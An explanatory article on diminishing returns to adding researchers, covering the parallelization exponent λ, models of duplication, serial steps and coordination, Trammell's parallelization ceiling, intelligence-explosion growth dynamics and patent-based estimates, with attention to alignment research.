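# Diminishing returns to adding alignment researchers: the parallelization exponent and its evidence

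## What the parallelization exponent measures

In growth economics, the parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), describes how the pace of research depends on the number of people doing it at the same time. If λ equals 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is below 1, the pace less than doubles, typically because some researchers duplicate others' work, a loss economists call "stepping on toes".

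Growth economists mostly apply the exponent to whole countries, but the same question comes up in any field that people propose to expand. One such field is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and on checking that they do. The question there is how much faster the work would go if the number of researchers doubled.

The value of λ matters most if time is short. With no deadline, a small field would eventually reach the same results as a large one, and λ would matter only for cost. But developers may build superintelligence on a schedule that alignment researchers do not control. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of his work, the growth economist describes many experts' worry that a misaligned superintelligence could cause catastrophe, possibly human extinction. If the schedule is fixed, funders can pay for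 more people but not more years, so a good deal depends on how well people substitute for years.

### The growth equation

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research institute Epoch AI, write the standard relation between research and progress like this:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology that the knowledge makes possible. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and the left side is a proportional growth rate, so a value of 0.02 per year means that the stock grows by 2 percent a year. I is research effort at a given moment, measured in researchers, researcher-equivalents or price-adjusted spending. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the general productivity of research and converts the units. β (beta) determines how quickly the growth rate from a given effort falls as knowledge accumulates.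 λ (lambda) is the exponent on effort.

If the number of researchers doubles from I to 2I and everything else stays fixed, the right side of the equation grows by a factor of 2^λ, whatever the values of θ and A. With λ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, that factor is about 1.41, so a field with twice the staff moves 41 percent faster and would need four times the staff to move twice as fast. At λ = 0, the extra people would add nothing.

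The parallelization exponent λ relates research effort I to the current rate of progress, given the existing stock of knowledge A, and it also affects how long a field takes to reach a milestone. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation and find that, if β is above zero and effort stays constant, A^β rises over any period in proportion to the length of the period times I^λ. The time needed to reach a given milestone is therefore proportional to 1/I^λ. With λ = 0.5, a milestone ten years away for the present staff is about seven years away for twice the staff. If the present staff is 100 people, they would need 1,000 person-years to reach it, while 200 people would need about 1,410. Reaching the milestone about three years earlier therefore takes about 410 more person-years.

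### Three reasons why research slows down

People who complain of diminishing returns in research can have quite different things in mind, and only one of them is λ.

λ describes the loss that comes from people working at the same time. This loss appears as soon as the field grows, and it would go away if the field shrank.

The loss that β describes comes from what the field already knows, so even a single researcher working alone for decades would suffer from it. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Economists call this "fishing out", or say that ideas are getting harder to find. A β above zero is still compatible with researchers becoming more productive in absolute terms. Jones writes his equation for the amount of new knowledge instead of its growth rate, with an exponent φ (phi) on the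 existing stock of knowledge, A. Dividing through by A shows that β = 1 − φ. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of knowledge makes a researcher 41 percent more productive, since past discoveries help with new ones. The growth rate still falls, because the researcher's output has risen by less than the stock.

The growth equation has no term for serial time, the calendar time that work needs because each step depends on the one before. If an experiment requires training a model for two months, the result takes two months whether five or fifty researchers are waiting for it. Taken literally, the equation implies that for any λ above zero, enough researchers could reach any milestone arbitrarily soon.

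Serial time is easy to mistake for a low λ. A project might have two years of sequential steps and two years of work that can be divided perfectly among its staff. The original team would finish in four years, a team twice as large in three, and a team four times as large in two and a half. Fitting the growth equation to these figures would give a λ of about 0.42 for the first doubling and about 0.26 for the second, even though nobody duplicated anyone's work. The distinction matters because better coordination can reduce duplication but cannot shorten an experiment that has to run its course.

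### What the next researcher adds

λ is also directly relevant to the decision funders usually face, which is whether to pay for one more person (the marginal researcher) rather than whether to double a field.

If the field's yearly progress is c · I^λ, where I is the number of researchers and c covers everything else that affects progress, then the average contribution per researcher is c · I^(λ−1). The contribution of one more researcher is the slope of the total, λ · c · I^(λ−1), which is λ times the average.

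Suppose a field of 100 people with λ = 0.5 produces 100 units of progress a year. A 101st person raises the total to about 100.5. The newcomer may well produce a full unit, but the other hundred then contribute about half a unit less, because some of them find that a colleague has already done what they were working on. The shortfall grows as more people join. The second hundred would together add about 41 units, or 0.41 each.

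We therefore can't judge the value of an extra researcher by that researcher's own output. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, build this mistake into their model of commercial research. Each firm is small, takes the productivity of research as given, and so believes that another unit of its own research will yield as much as the average unit. The yield to society is lower because firms duplicate one another's work, sometimes by accident and sometimes in a deliberate race for a patent. On its own, this mistake would lead a market to do too much research.

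A λ below 1 is a poor argument against hiring, because an added researcher who contributes half as much as the average one can still be worth the cost if the average contribution is valuable enough. When Jones and Williams fitted their model to data, they found that the market usually produces too little research despite duplication, mainly because inventors capture only part of the value they create. The exceptions required both extremely strong duplication and a very high interest rate.

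The discussion so far treats researchers as interchangeable. Erdil and colleagues, citing work by Ekerdt and Wu, note that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one, as one would expect if a field hires its strongest candidates first. This difference in productivity would exist even if no two researchers ever worked on the same thing, but it would still lower an estimate of λ based only on headcount.

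### From Romer to Jones

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990), a founding paper of modern growth theory, used a simpler equation. It set new knowledge per year equal to a constant times the human capital in research times the existing stock of knowledge. Dividing by the stock gives a growth rate proportional to research effort, which is the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 0.

Romer wrote that he assumed both values largely for analytical convenience; he did not claim to have measured them. He considered the assumption about researchers (λ = 1) unimportant for the dynamics of his model. He wrote that the assumption about knowledge (β = 0) makes unbounded growth possible, so that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He left whether research opportunities were petering out as an empirical question, though he saw no sign of it in recent history.

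Under these assumptions, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the economy's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this. According to his 2004 chapter, the number of scientists and engineers in research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while growth in American income per person stayed close to its trend since 1870 of 1.8 percent a year. On Romer's assumptions, growth should also have risen about eightfold.

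Jones kept the structure of Romer's model and relaxed both assumptions. Economists call the result "semi-endogenous" growth because progress still comes from research that people within the model choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on things the model takes as given, above all population growth. With β above zero, A^(−β) shrinks as knowledge accumulates, so the growth rate holds steady only if I^λ rises fast enough to compensate. In the long run, knowledge therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, and a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do AI research.

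In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, efficiency improvements take the place of population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. It is the easiest quantity to estimate from long-run data, because one can divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. But r alone does not determine how much doubling the staff would speed up research. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 has the same r as a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and the two would look alike over the long run, yet doubling the staff today would speed up the first by 100 percent and the second by 41 percent. Jones's evidence has the same limitation. It counts heavily against the combination of λ = 1 and β = 0, but it is consistent with a λ of 1 and a larger β. Authors often handle this by assuming one of the two values.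 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, cites a β of 3.1 for the American economy that depends on setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.5, the same ratio would imply a β of about 1.55.

### What one must assume to apply the equation to alignment

Economists devised the equation to study productivity and have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. Applying it to alignment requires further assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

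One assumption behind applying the exponent to alignment is that progress forms a measurable stock. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues can track how much less computation each new version needs to play equally well. For national economies, the standard measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not account for, but even this is unreliable. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of its growth in China after 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and the other of roughly zero. Alignment has no agreed measure comparable to either of these.

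The difficulty is smaller for λ than for β. Suppose two people score alignment progress on different scales but agree on the order of the milestones and on when the field passed each one. They will disagree about β, which depends on the scale, but they can still agree on λ, because the factor 2^λ describes only how much faster the field moves from where it is to the next milestone. So the question about doubling makes sense without a unit of alignment progress, provided people can recognise a milestone when the field reaches it. Estimating λ from past records is harder, since effort and knowledge usually grow together and one has to separate their effects.

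To use the equation, an analyst must also define the research input. Erdil and colleagues note that for chess engines, one could count either the people on the leading projects or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base, and this changes the estimated returns. A count for alignment could similarly include only people who call themselves alignment researchers, or also academics whose work on understanding neural networks happens to be useful, or AI systems that do part of the research. If computing power for experiments grows along with the headcount and the analyst leaves it out, they will attribute its contribution to the researchers.

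Finally, λ has to stay roughly the same as the field grows. A constant exponent is a mathematical convenience, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a version in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Each doubling of the field then adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate, so the measured exponent declines as the field grows. With effort counted in researchers, it would be about 0.22 in a field of 100 people and about 0.11 in a field of 10,000. If research behaves like that, an exponent estimated from a whole country's research would be too low for a field as small as alignment.

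## Theory: why more researchers at once yield less than proportional progress

The growth equation includes λ but doesn't explain why adding researchers yields less than proportional progress. Several simple models offer explanations. In most of them, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, but their predictions for the next doubling differ, which matters a lot for extrapolation.

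The models can be compared by their local exponent, which is the λ that would account for one particular doubling in the number of researchers. For example, a doubling that raises progress by 41 percent has a local exponent of 0.5. If research followed the growth equation exactly, the local exponent would be the same for any number of researchers. The numbers in these models are illustrations, not estimates.

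### Duplicated search

Suppose a problem has 100 directions that look equally good, and each of N researchers picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Any one researcher misses a given direction with probability 0.99, so all N miss it with probability 0.99^N. The expected number of directions that somebody covers is therefore

100 × (1 − 0.99^N)

Fifty researchers cover about 39 directions, 100 cover about 63, and 200 cover about 87. The first doubling multiplies coverage by 1.60, a local exponent of 0.68, and doubling again multiplies it by only 1.37, a local exponent of 0.45.

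Doubling from N researchers multiplies coverage by 1 + 0.99^N, where 0.99^N is the share of directions the original N missed. If the problem had 1,000 good directions, going from 100 to 200 researchers would multiply coverage by 1.90, for a local exponent of 0.93. Duplication therefore depends on headcount relative to the number of directions worth trying, so a small field with few promising directions can duplicate more work than a large field with many.

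The history of the laser partly fits this pattern. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015) recount in *Scientific Collaboration* that half a dozen teams raced to build the first laser, and Theodore Maiman, working alone, beat them in 1960. Three teams at Bell Laboratories then competed to build another kind of laser. They worked independently on similar scientific problems, so they probably solved some of the same problems several times over. The duplication was only partial, since the teams were trying different materials.

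A second attempt at the same direction isn't always wasted. Suppose that a researcher who picks a good direction still fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to the direction. Then 100 researchers succeed in about 39 directions and 200 succeed in about 63, so the local exponent for this doubling is 0.68, compared with 0.45 if every attempt succeeded. Duplication wastes less effort when research is hard, because the first person to try a direction often fails.

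In the search model, a worse-coordinated field can have a higher λ, so a low λ is not a reliable sign of poor coordination. Suppose half of all researchers crowd into ten fashionable directions and the other half spread over the remaining 90. A hundred researchers now cover about 48 directions, instead of the 63 they would cover by choosing at random. If newcomers split in the same way, doubling the field raises coverage to about 71. The local exponent is then 0.54, higher than under random choice, because the crowding left more directions for newcomers to find. A planner who could assign one researcher to each direction would get an exponent of exactly 1 up to 100 researchers and exactly 0 after that.

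### Keeping only the best result

Returns can diminish even if no two researchers do the same thing. Suppose that in each round of research, n researchers try different ways of improving the current best method. Everyone starts the next round from the largest improvement, and the other n − 1 go unused. Expected progress per round is then the expected size of the largest of the n improvements, which depends on how often very large improvements occur.

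With a Pareto tail, the probability that an attempt's quality exceeds x is x^(−a), for x of at least 1. The best of n attempts tends to lie near the level that only one attempt in n exceeds, and setting x^(−a) equal to 1/n gives x = n^(1/a). The expected best therefore grows as n^(1/a), so λ is 1/a regardless of the field's size. With a = 2, λ is 0.5, and the expected best is about 18 for 100 attempts and about 25 for 200. A smaller a means more frequent breakthroughs and a higher λ, but λ stays below 1 because a has to exceed 1 for the average quality to be finite.

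With an exponential tail, the probability of a quality above x is e^(−x), and very good results are much rarer. The same reasoning gives x = ln n for the best of n attempts. The exact expected value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is 5.19 for 100 attempts and 5.88 for 200. Each further doubling adds about 0.69, however large the field already is, so the local exponent keeps falling. It is 0.30 between 10 and 20 attempts, 0.18 between 100 and 200, and 0.13 between 1,000 and 2,000. This is one way to derive the logarithmic rule that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers as an alternative to a constant exponent.

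Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per round multiplies progress by ten if the tail is Pareto, but by only 1.9 if it is exponential. An analyst with a hundred past results could hardly tell which tail produced them, because the tails differ in rare results that a sample of that size may not contain. Which tail applies also depends on how one scores quality. If x has an exponential tail, then e^x has a Pareto tail, so two people who rank every result identically could still disagree about the tail.

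The argument depends on the rounds because they let researchers build on each other's improvements. Without that, one person making 200 attempts in a row would do as well as 200 people making one attempt each. Returns would still diminish, but β (ideas getting harder to find) would account for this, not the number of people working at the same time. In the model with rounds, attempts made simultaneously yield less than the same number made in sequence. With the exponential tail, ten rounds of 100 attempts yield a total improvement of about 52. Doubling the attempts in each round raises this to about 59, whereas doubling the number of rounds raises it to about 104.

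### Steps that must come in order

Computer scientists have a standard formula for work that people or machines can only partly divide. Amdahl's law, from 1967, concerns a program of which a share s has to run in sequence while N processors divide the rest among themselves. The program then runs faster by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With a serial share of 20 percent, two processors give a speedup of 1.67, four give 2.5, eight give 3.33 and sixteen give 4. The speedup stays below 5 however many processors are added. The local exponents for these four doublings are 0.74, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.26.

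When the law is applied to a field of research, a "20 percent serial share" can mean 20 percent of the field's current calendar time or 20 percent of the time one person would need to do the whole job alone. If a field of 100 people currently spends 20 percent of its calendar time on steps that no one can divide, then N counts multiples of the present staff, and doubling the field makes it 1.67 times as fast. If the serial steps would instead take 20 percent of one person's time, a field of 100 already spends about 96 percent of its calendar time on them, because the rest of the work is divided among 100 people. Doubling that field would speed it up by only 2 percent.

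Experiments that take a fixed time are the obvious candidate for the serial part of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes human judgement as another candidate for people who work with AI agents. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and in some fraction of them, the novel ones, an agent cannot infer what the human wants. The human has to make those decisions and check the output. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort.

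Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows directly from the assumptions and is not a finding. Liang thinks the assumption most likely to fail is that agents do not learn during a task. If they did learn, and the share of novel decisions fell as they worked, human effort could grow only logarithmically with the size of the task. The model is therefore best read as a claim about where a serial bottleneck would occur if agents kept their present limits.

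Gustafson's law, from 1988, is the usual reply to Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law gives how much sooner more processors finish a fixed task, while Gustafson's gives how much more work they can do in a fixed time. If the serial part takes 20 percent of the available time however large the job is, 100 processors do 0.2 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.2 times as much work as one, and 200 do 160.2 times as much, so the local exponent is almost exactly 1.

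Both laws are correct, and research includes both kinds of work. Tests of many AI systems for many kinds of failure do not depend on one another, so twice the staff can run about twice as many in a year. But when a field needs a theory in which each result rests on the last, twice the staff may well produce more results without reaching the final one much sooner. Liang similarly expects AI agents to expand routine work without speeding up exploration at the frontier. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, claims that his colleagues do not "stack", meaning that adding people does not shorten the time to a solution in proportion. This would follow if the central problems of alignment form long chains in which each step depends on the last.

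### The cost of coordination

A third rule of thumb from computing is Brooks's law (1975), that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Liang's summary of the reason is that communication overhead rises with the square of the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling a group from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

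Suppose every researcher in an organisation spends 12 minutes (0.5 percent) of a 40-hour week keeping up with each colleague. In a group of 50, this takes about a quarter of everyone's time, so the group does as much research as 38 people would with no coordination. A group of 100 spends about half its time on coordination and does the work of just over 50 people. The local exponent for the doubling from 50 to 100 is 0.42. A group of 200 would spend practically all its time keeping up and do the work of one person. Total output falls in this second doubling, so the local exponent is sharply negative and no positive λ could describe the change.

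No field is run this way. Suppose the same researchers work in teams of ten and talk only to their own team, while the team leads talk to each other. At the same 12 minutes per contact, 100 people do the work of about 95 and 200 people do the work of about 189, which brings the exponent back to 0.99. Organisation can remove nearly all of the quadratic communication overhead, but some of the conversations it cuts would have told people that another team was already working on their problem, so some of the time saved is lost to duplicated research.

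Brooks was also writing about late projects, where the busiest people have to train newcomers. Training slows the work only temporarily, which can easily ruin a project with ten weeks left but matters much less to a field with ten years. Coordination also takes more time when each person produces more, because colleagues have to keep up with that output. The best team size in Liang's model therefore shrinks as AI agents improve. If the team size is chosen well, a task four times as large takes four times the human effort but only about twice the calendar time.

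### Weaker recruits

If people who join a field later are less able than those who joined early, or fit its problems less well, the measured exponent can look the same as one caused by duplication. Suppose each of the first hundred researchers contributes one unit a year and each of the second hundred contributes 0.6. Doubling the headcount then raises output from 100 to 160, which gives a local exponent of 0.68. The duplicated-search model gave the same value for the step from 50 to 100 researchers, so an economist with data only on headcount and total output could not tell the two causes apart.

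The difference between duplication and weaker recruits would show up in the work of existing researchers, because only duplication makes some of it redundant. Better training or higher pay could help with weak recruits, while a shared list of open projects could reduce duplication.

The two losses also compound. If the second hundred researchers count for only 60 in the search model with 100 directions, the number of directions covered rises from 63 to 80 instead of 87, which gives a local exponent of 0.33 for the doubling. With two moderate losses, doubling the number of researchers can therefore yield only about a quarter more progress.

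Later recruits need not be weaker than earlier ones. A young field with little money and no reputation may at first attract only people who already care about its problems, and may draw stronger candidates once it can offer secure jobs. Its measured exponent would then be higher than the loss from duplication alone would suggest. Copies of a single AI system are all equally able, though also prone to the same mistakes. An exponent estimated from human hiring includes a decline in ability that such copies would not show.

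### Division of labour and collaboration

The mechanisms so far mostly lower λ, but a larger field also has advantages, one of which is that its members can specialise. If a project needs a statistician, an engineer and a theorist, three specialists will probably get more done than three generalists who each do a third of everything. Skills can also be complementary. In a group with many theorists and one engineer, a second engineer may raise output by more than the average member contributes. Returns can therefore be more than proportional for a while in a field that is short of some essential skill.

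These gains tend to run out. Once every specialism has enough people, doubling the field again only adds people to work that others are already doing, such as a second statistician doing the first one's work, and the problems of duplication and coordination return. The exponent should therefore be highest, and possibly above 1, in small fields that have not yet divided their labour.

Scientific teams have grown, and by 2000 only one article in five had a single author and the average team had four members. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert show that this growth does not imply that two researchers working together are more than twice as productive as one. They model a problem as a sequence of l steps, where a researcher passes each step with probability p in each unit of time. Collaborators share every step that any one of them passes, but do not help each other in any other way. A group of k people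 thus passes a step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as in duplicated search. With p = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 for one person, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three, so each additional member adds less than the one before.

The first group to finish receives the whole reward and splits it equally among its members. This reflects the priority rule in science, which gives credit to whoever publishes first. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert simulated millions of such races with ten steps and p = 0.5, for every way of dividing up to ten researchers into groups. For three researchers, the rewards per unit of time were as follows.

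| Arrangement of three researchers | Reward rate for each person | Total for the community |
|---|---|---|
| All work alone | 0.417 | 1.251 |
| Two collaborate, one works alone | 0.720 for each collaborator, 0.107 for the loner | 1.547 |
| All three collaborate | 0.590 | 1.770 |

When two of the three collaborate, each gains 0.303. Only about 0.099 of this comes from the faster solution. The other 0.204 is reward that would have gone to the third researcher. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert call this the "predatory effect", and it can produce increasing returns. A group of five passes a step only 3 percent more often than a group of four, but when the two groups compete, the group of five collects 57 percent more reward.

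These increasing returns apply to a group's share of the credit. The reward for solving the problem is fixed, so the community's total depends only on how quickly somebody solves it, and that total has decreasing returns. Two collaborators reach 1.536 and ten reach 1.998, so five times as many people go about 30 percent faster, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.16. The head of a laboratory could truthfully report that its last few hires were worth more than their salaries, even if most of the gain came at the expense of other laboratories. A funder who cares about the whole field would be wrong to generalise from that report.

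The figure of 0.16 depends heavily on how easy the steps are. With p = 0.5, a lone researcher needs two units of time per step on average, and no group can take less than one, so even a very large group only doubles the speed. But if the steps are harder, with p = 0.1, their formula implies that ten collaborators pass steps about 6.5 times as often as one person, an exponent of about 0.81.

The total also depends on whether researchers share their results. Ten researchers who keep their results to themselves reach only 1.442, less than two who share. In this model, a funder with ten isolated researchers would gain more from getting them to share results than from hiring. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert chose assumptions unfavourable to collaboration, leaving out the ways in which colleagues catch each other's errors or come up with ideas together. They also consider specialists, and find that one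 expert per step, who passes it with probability 0.75, does as well as two generalists. The model therefore allows for increasing returns from specialisation, but it removes the popular argument that collaboration is evidence of such returns, since scientists would have reason to collaborate without them.

### Trammell's ceiling

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds it implausible that, as the growth equation implies, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts by contrasting research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only to the extent that they can divide the work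 into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results.

His main example is a robot factory that wants to produce robots more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join the team today, the factory will not have doubled its productivity ten minutes from now. Someone has to identify possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory improves. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many ideas at once, but without one, adding people cannot eliminate the time it takes to do these steps in sequence.

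Trammell concludes that existing tools and methods set a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once, its parallelization ceiling. He calls these tools and methods "parallelization technology". Effective research effort is whichever is smaller, the raw inputs or the amount that this technology can absorb:

effective effort = min(raw inputs, parallelization ceiling)

In a hypothetical field of 300 people with a ceiling of 500, growing from 300 to 500 people raises progress proportionally if no other loss applies, and growing from 500 to 600 adds nothing. The local exponent is therefore 0.74 for the doubling from 300 to 600 and zero for the next doubling.

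Trammell names two sources of the ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computing power allows more runs at once, but shortening each run takes something else, such as faster chips. The second is the need to coordinate, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

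Trammell uses a calculation to argue that adding chips would not let a developer run every possible experiment at once and keep the best. A model with ten trillion parameters, even if each were a single bit, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with current technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

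Better tools can raise the ceiling. Trammell cites Anthropic's "agent teams", which let a project use more computing power at once by coordinating many AI agents. He also expects a large one-time jump when AI systems replace human researchers, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. After that, the ceiling would rise only as fast as the technology improved, and improving it is a research problem with the same kind of limits.

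This matters most for the theory that AI systems could set off an "intelligence explosion" by improving themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the optimistic case for such feedback, in the sense that the authors think it could overcome diminishing returns. In the simplest version, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these researchers then find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

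1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as effective research inputs. It never gets in the way, and the conventional conclusions hold.
2. The ceiling rises faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs. An explosion still happens, but it is slower.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

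Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that if research effort consists of AI labour on a fixed stock of chips, it rises in proportion to the efficiency of the algorithms, A. By the growth equation, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Suppose, again for illustration, that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Each tenfold improvement in the algorithms multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, and growth explodes. If the ceiling is binding and rises only as A^0.8, the exponent on A becomes 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.1, and each tenfold improvement multiplies the growth rate by about 1.26. If the ceiling rises as A^0.6, the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential. If it rises more slowly than that, the growth rate falls. All of these outcomes have the same λ and β, so estimates of those two numbers would not be enough to tell which one will occur.

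Ord reaches a related result from what he calls the generation time, which is how long AI systems take to produce their successors. Capability can go to infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A fixed minimum rules this out, however large the improvement in each generation, because it limits how many generations can occur by any date. With a minimum of three months, for instance, there are at most four generations a year. Ord's minimum corresponds to the serial depth in Trammell's account and does not depend on coordination.

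*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* contains a ceiling of a different origin, in which the scarce factor is human labour. L human researchers work alongside an amount X of AI labour, and AI systems can do a share α of the research tasks. Research capacity can exceed neither L + X nor

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, a number below 1, measures how easily more work on some tasks makes up for less work on others. With 100 human researchers and 80 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 2,500 researcher-equivalents if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches zero, so that every task is indispensable, it falls to 500, or five times the human staff. This is Amdahl's limit for a serial share of 20 percent, with the human-only tasks in the place of the serial steps.

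Hiring more people raises the human-labour ceiling in proportion, but would not do the same for Trammell's. The human-labour ceiling also disappears once AI systems can do everything, which is when Trammell expects his ceiling to start to matter. He thinks parallelization technology has historically developed fast enough that a lack of research inputs was usually the more important bottleneck. If he is right, past data on research contain little information about where his ceiling lies, because it has seldom limited progress.

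The factory example shows that some ceiling exists, which is enough to refute the growth equation as a description of unlimited effort. It does not show that the ceiling is near. An equation that fails in the extreme case of ten minutes could still work well for a field that doubles over five years. Ord similarly thinks that a model whose output goes to infinity can still be useful over a limited range, and he doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. A defender of constant λ could answer Trammell in the same way.

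The sharp corner in Trammell's formula is also a simplification. In the search model, a perfect planner faces the same kind of corner at 100 researchers, while researchers who choose independently face a gradual decline. Most fields probably lie between the two. Data from a gradual decline would look much like data from a field with a low λ, so a field approaching its ceiling could be mistaken for one that only has a strong stepping-on-toes effect.

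Research could also get past the ceiling without more researchers working at once. Trammell points out that individual AI systems could become more intelligent. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would shorten the time spent thinking between experiments without adding more researchers to coordinate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Parallelization technology could in principle be one of those sectors, in which case the same feedback would raise the ceiling. Trammell says researchers have barely studied whether it would rise fast enough, and he proposes experiments with growing numbers of AI agents.

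### Whether one exponent can cover a large increase

Suppose an analyst correctly calculates the exponent from a field's growth from 100 to 200 researchers, then uses it to predict what 1,000 would achieve. The prediction would be accurate only if the mechanism behind the diminishing returns produced a power law.

| Source of the loss | Exponent from 100 to 200 researchers | Predicted gain from 100 to 1,000 | Actual gain in the model |
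|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n, Pareto tail (a = 2) | 0.50 | 3.16 times | 3.16 times |
| Best of n, exponential tail | 0.18 | 1.51 times | 1.44 times |
| Random search among 100 directions | 0.45 | 2.82 times | 1.58 times |
| Serial steps taking 20 percent of the time of the first 100 researchers | 0.74 | 5.46 times | 3.57 times |

The exponent stays constant only in the Pareto case. In the other three, the analyst overestimates the gain, slightly for the exponential tail and greatly for random search. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a general reason to expect overestimates. A growing population of researchers could take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide. An early gain from specialisation would increase the error, since the analyst would be extrapolating from the most favourable part of the curve.

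All of these calculations hold a field's directions, tools and organisation fixed. Over several decades, a field finds new directions, builds better instruments and learns to organise larger groups, and each of these changes the point at which crowding sets in. If the number of good directions doubles whenever the number of researchers does, random search does not lower the exponent. So a constant λ can fit a long historical record quite well even if no fixed set of tools and problems would produce one. The same λ would probably overstate the gain from multiplying a field's staff within a year or two, before its tools and organisation can adapt.

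## Statistical estimates and assumed values of the exponent

Economists usually estimate λ by regression. They need a series for research effort, a series for new knowledge and some measure of the knowledge that already exists. In Jones's version of the growth equation, new knowledge per year equals θ · I^λ · A^φ, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

log(new knowledge) = log θ + λ · log I + φ · log A

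The coefficient on log I is then the estimate of λ. Suppose two countries draw on the same stock of knowledge, but one has twice as many researchers and produces 32 percent more patents. The estimate of λ from these two countries alone would be log 1.32 / log 2, or 0.40. A real regression averages over many such comparisons, and the term in log A corrects for differences in the stock of knowledge between countries or periods.

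Most studies measure new knowledge either by patents or by growth in total factor productivity. Patents are close to the work researchers do, but a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. Productivity is closer to what economists care about, but it also changes for many reasons unrelated to research. When productivity is the output measure, the left side of the regression is the logarithm of its growth rate, and the coefficient on log A is −β.

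### Estimates from patents

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected earlier estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* to choose plausible values for a growth model. Pakes and Griliches (1984) and Hall and co-authors (1988) related American firms' patents to their R&D. Kortum (1992, 1993) estimated similar patent equations for the United States. Porter and Stern (2000) compared OECD countries, using patents as the output and, as Erdil and colleagues note, full-time-equivalent researchers as the input. Two later studies, by Gong and co-authors and by Abdih and Joutz, fitted growth models to long time series. The last column of the table converts each exponent into the extra progress expected from doubling effort.

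| Study | Data or model | Estimated λ | Gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches, 1984 | Patents and R&D, American firms | 0.56 | 47% |
| Hall and co-authors, 1988 | Patents and R&D, American firms | 0.16 to 0.34 | 12 to 27% |
| Kortum, 1992 | Patents and R&D, United States | 0.13 to 0.20 | 9 to 15% |
| Kortum, 1993 | Patents and R&D, United States | 0.12 to 0.30 | 9 to 23% |
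| Porter and Stern, 2000 | Patents and researchers, OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | 15 to 80% |
| Gong and co-authors, 2004 | Modified Romer model, United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 7 to 39% |
| Abdih and Joutz, 2006 | Model of series that trend together, international | 0.21 | 16% |

No estimate reaches 1, and most are below 0.5. The ranges show how much the result changes when the same researchers change their specification, and they don't include sampling error. Porter and Stern's estimates differ by a factor of about four. Their simplest regressions give 0.39 to 0.48. When they allow for knowledge from other countries and for changes in research productivity over time, the range widens to between 0.30 and 0.85. A third set of regressions, which distinguishes spillovers by region, language and trade, gives 0.20 to 0.36.

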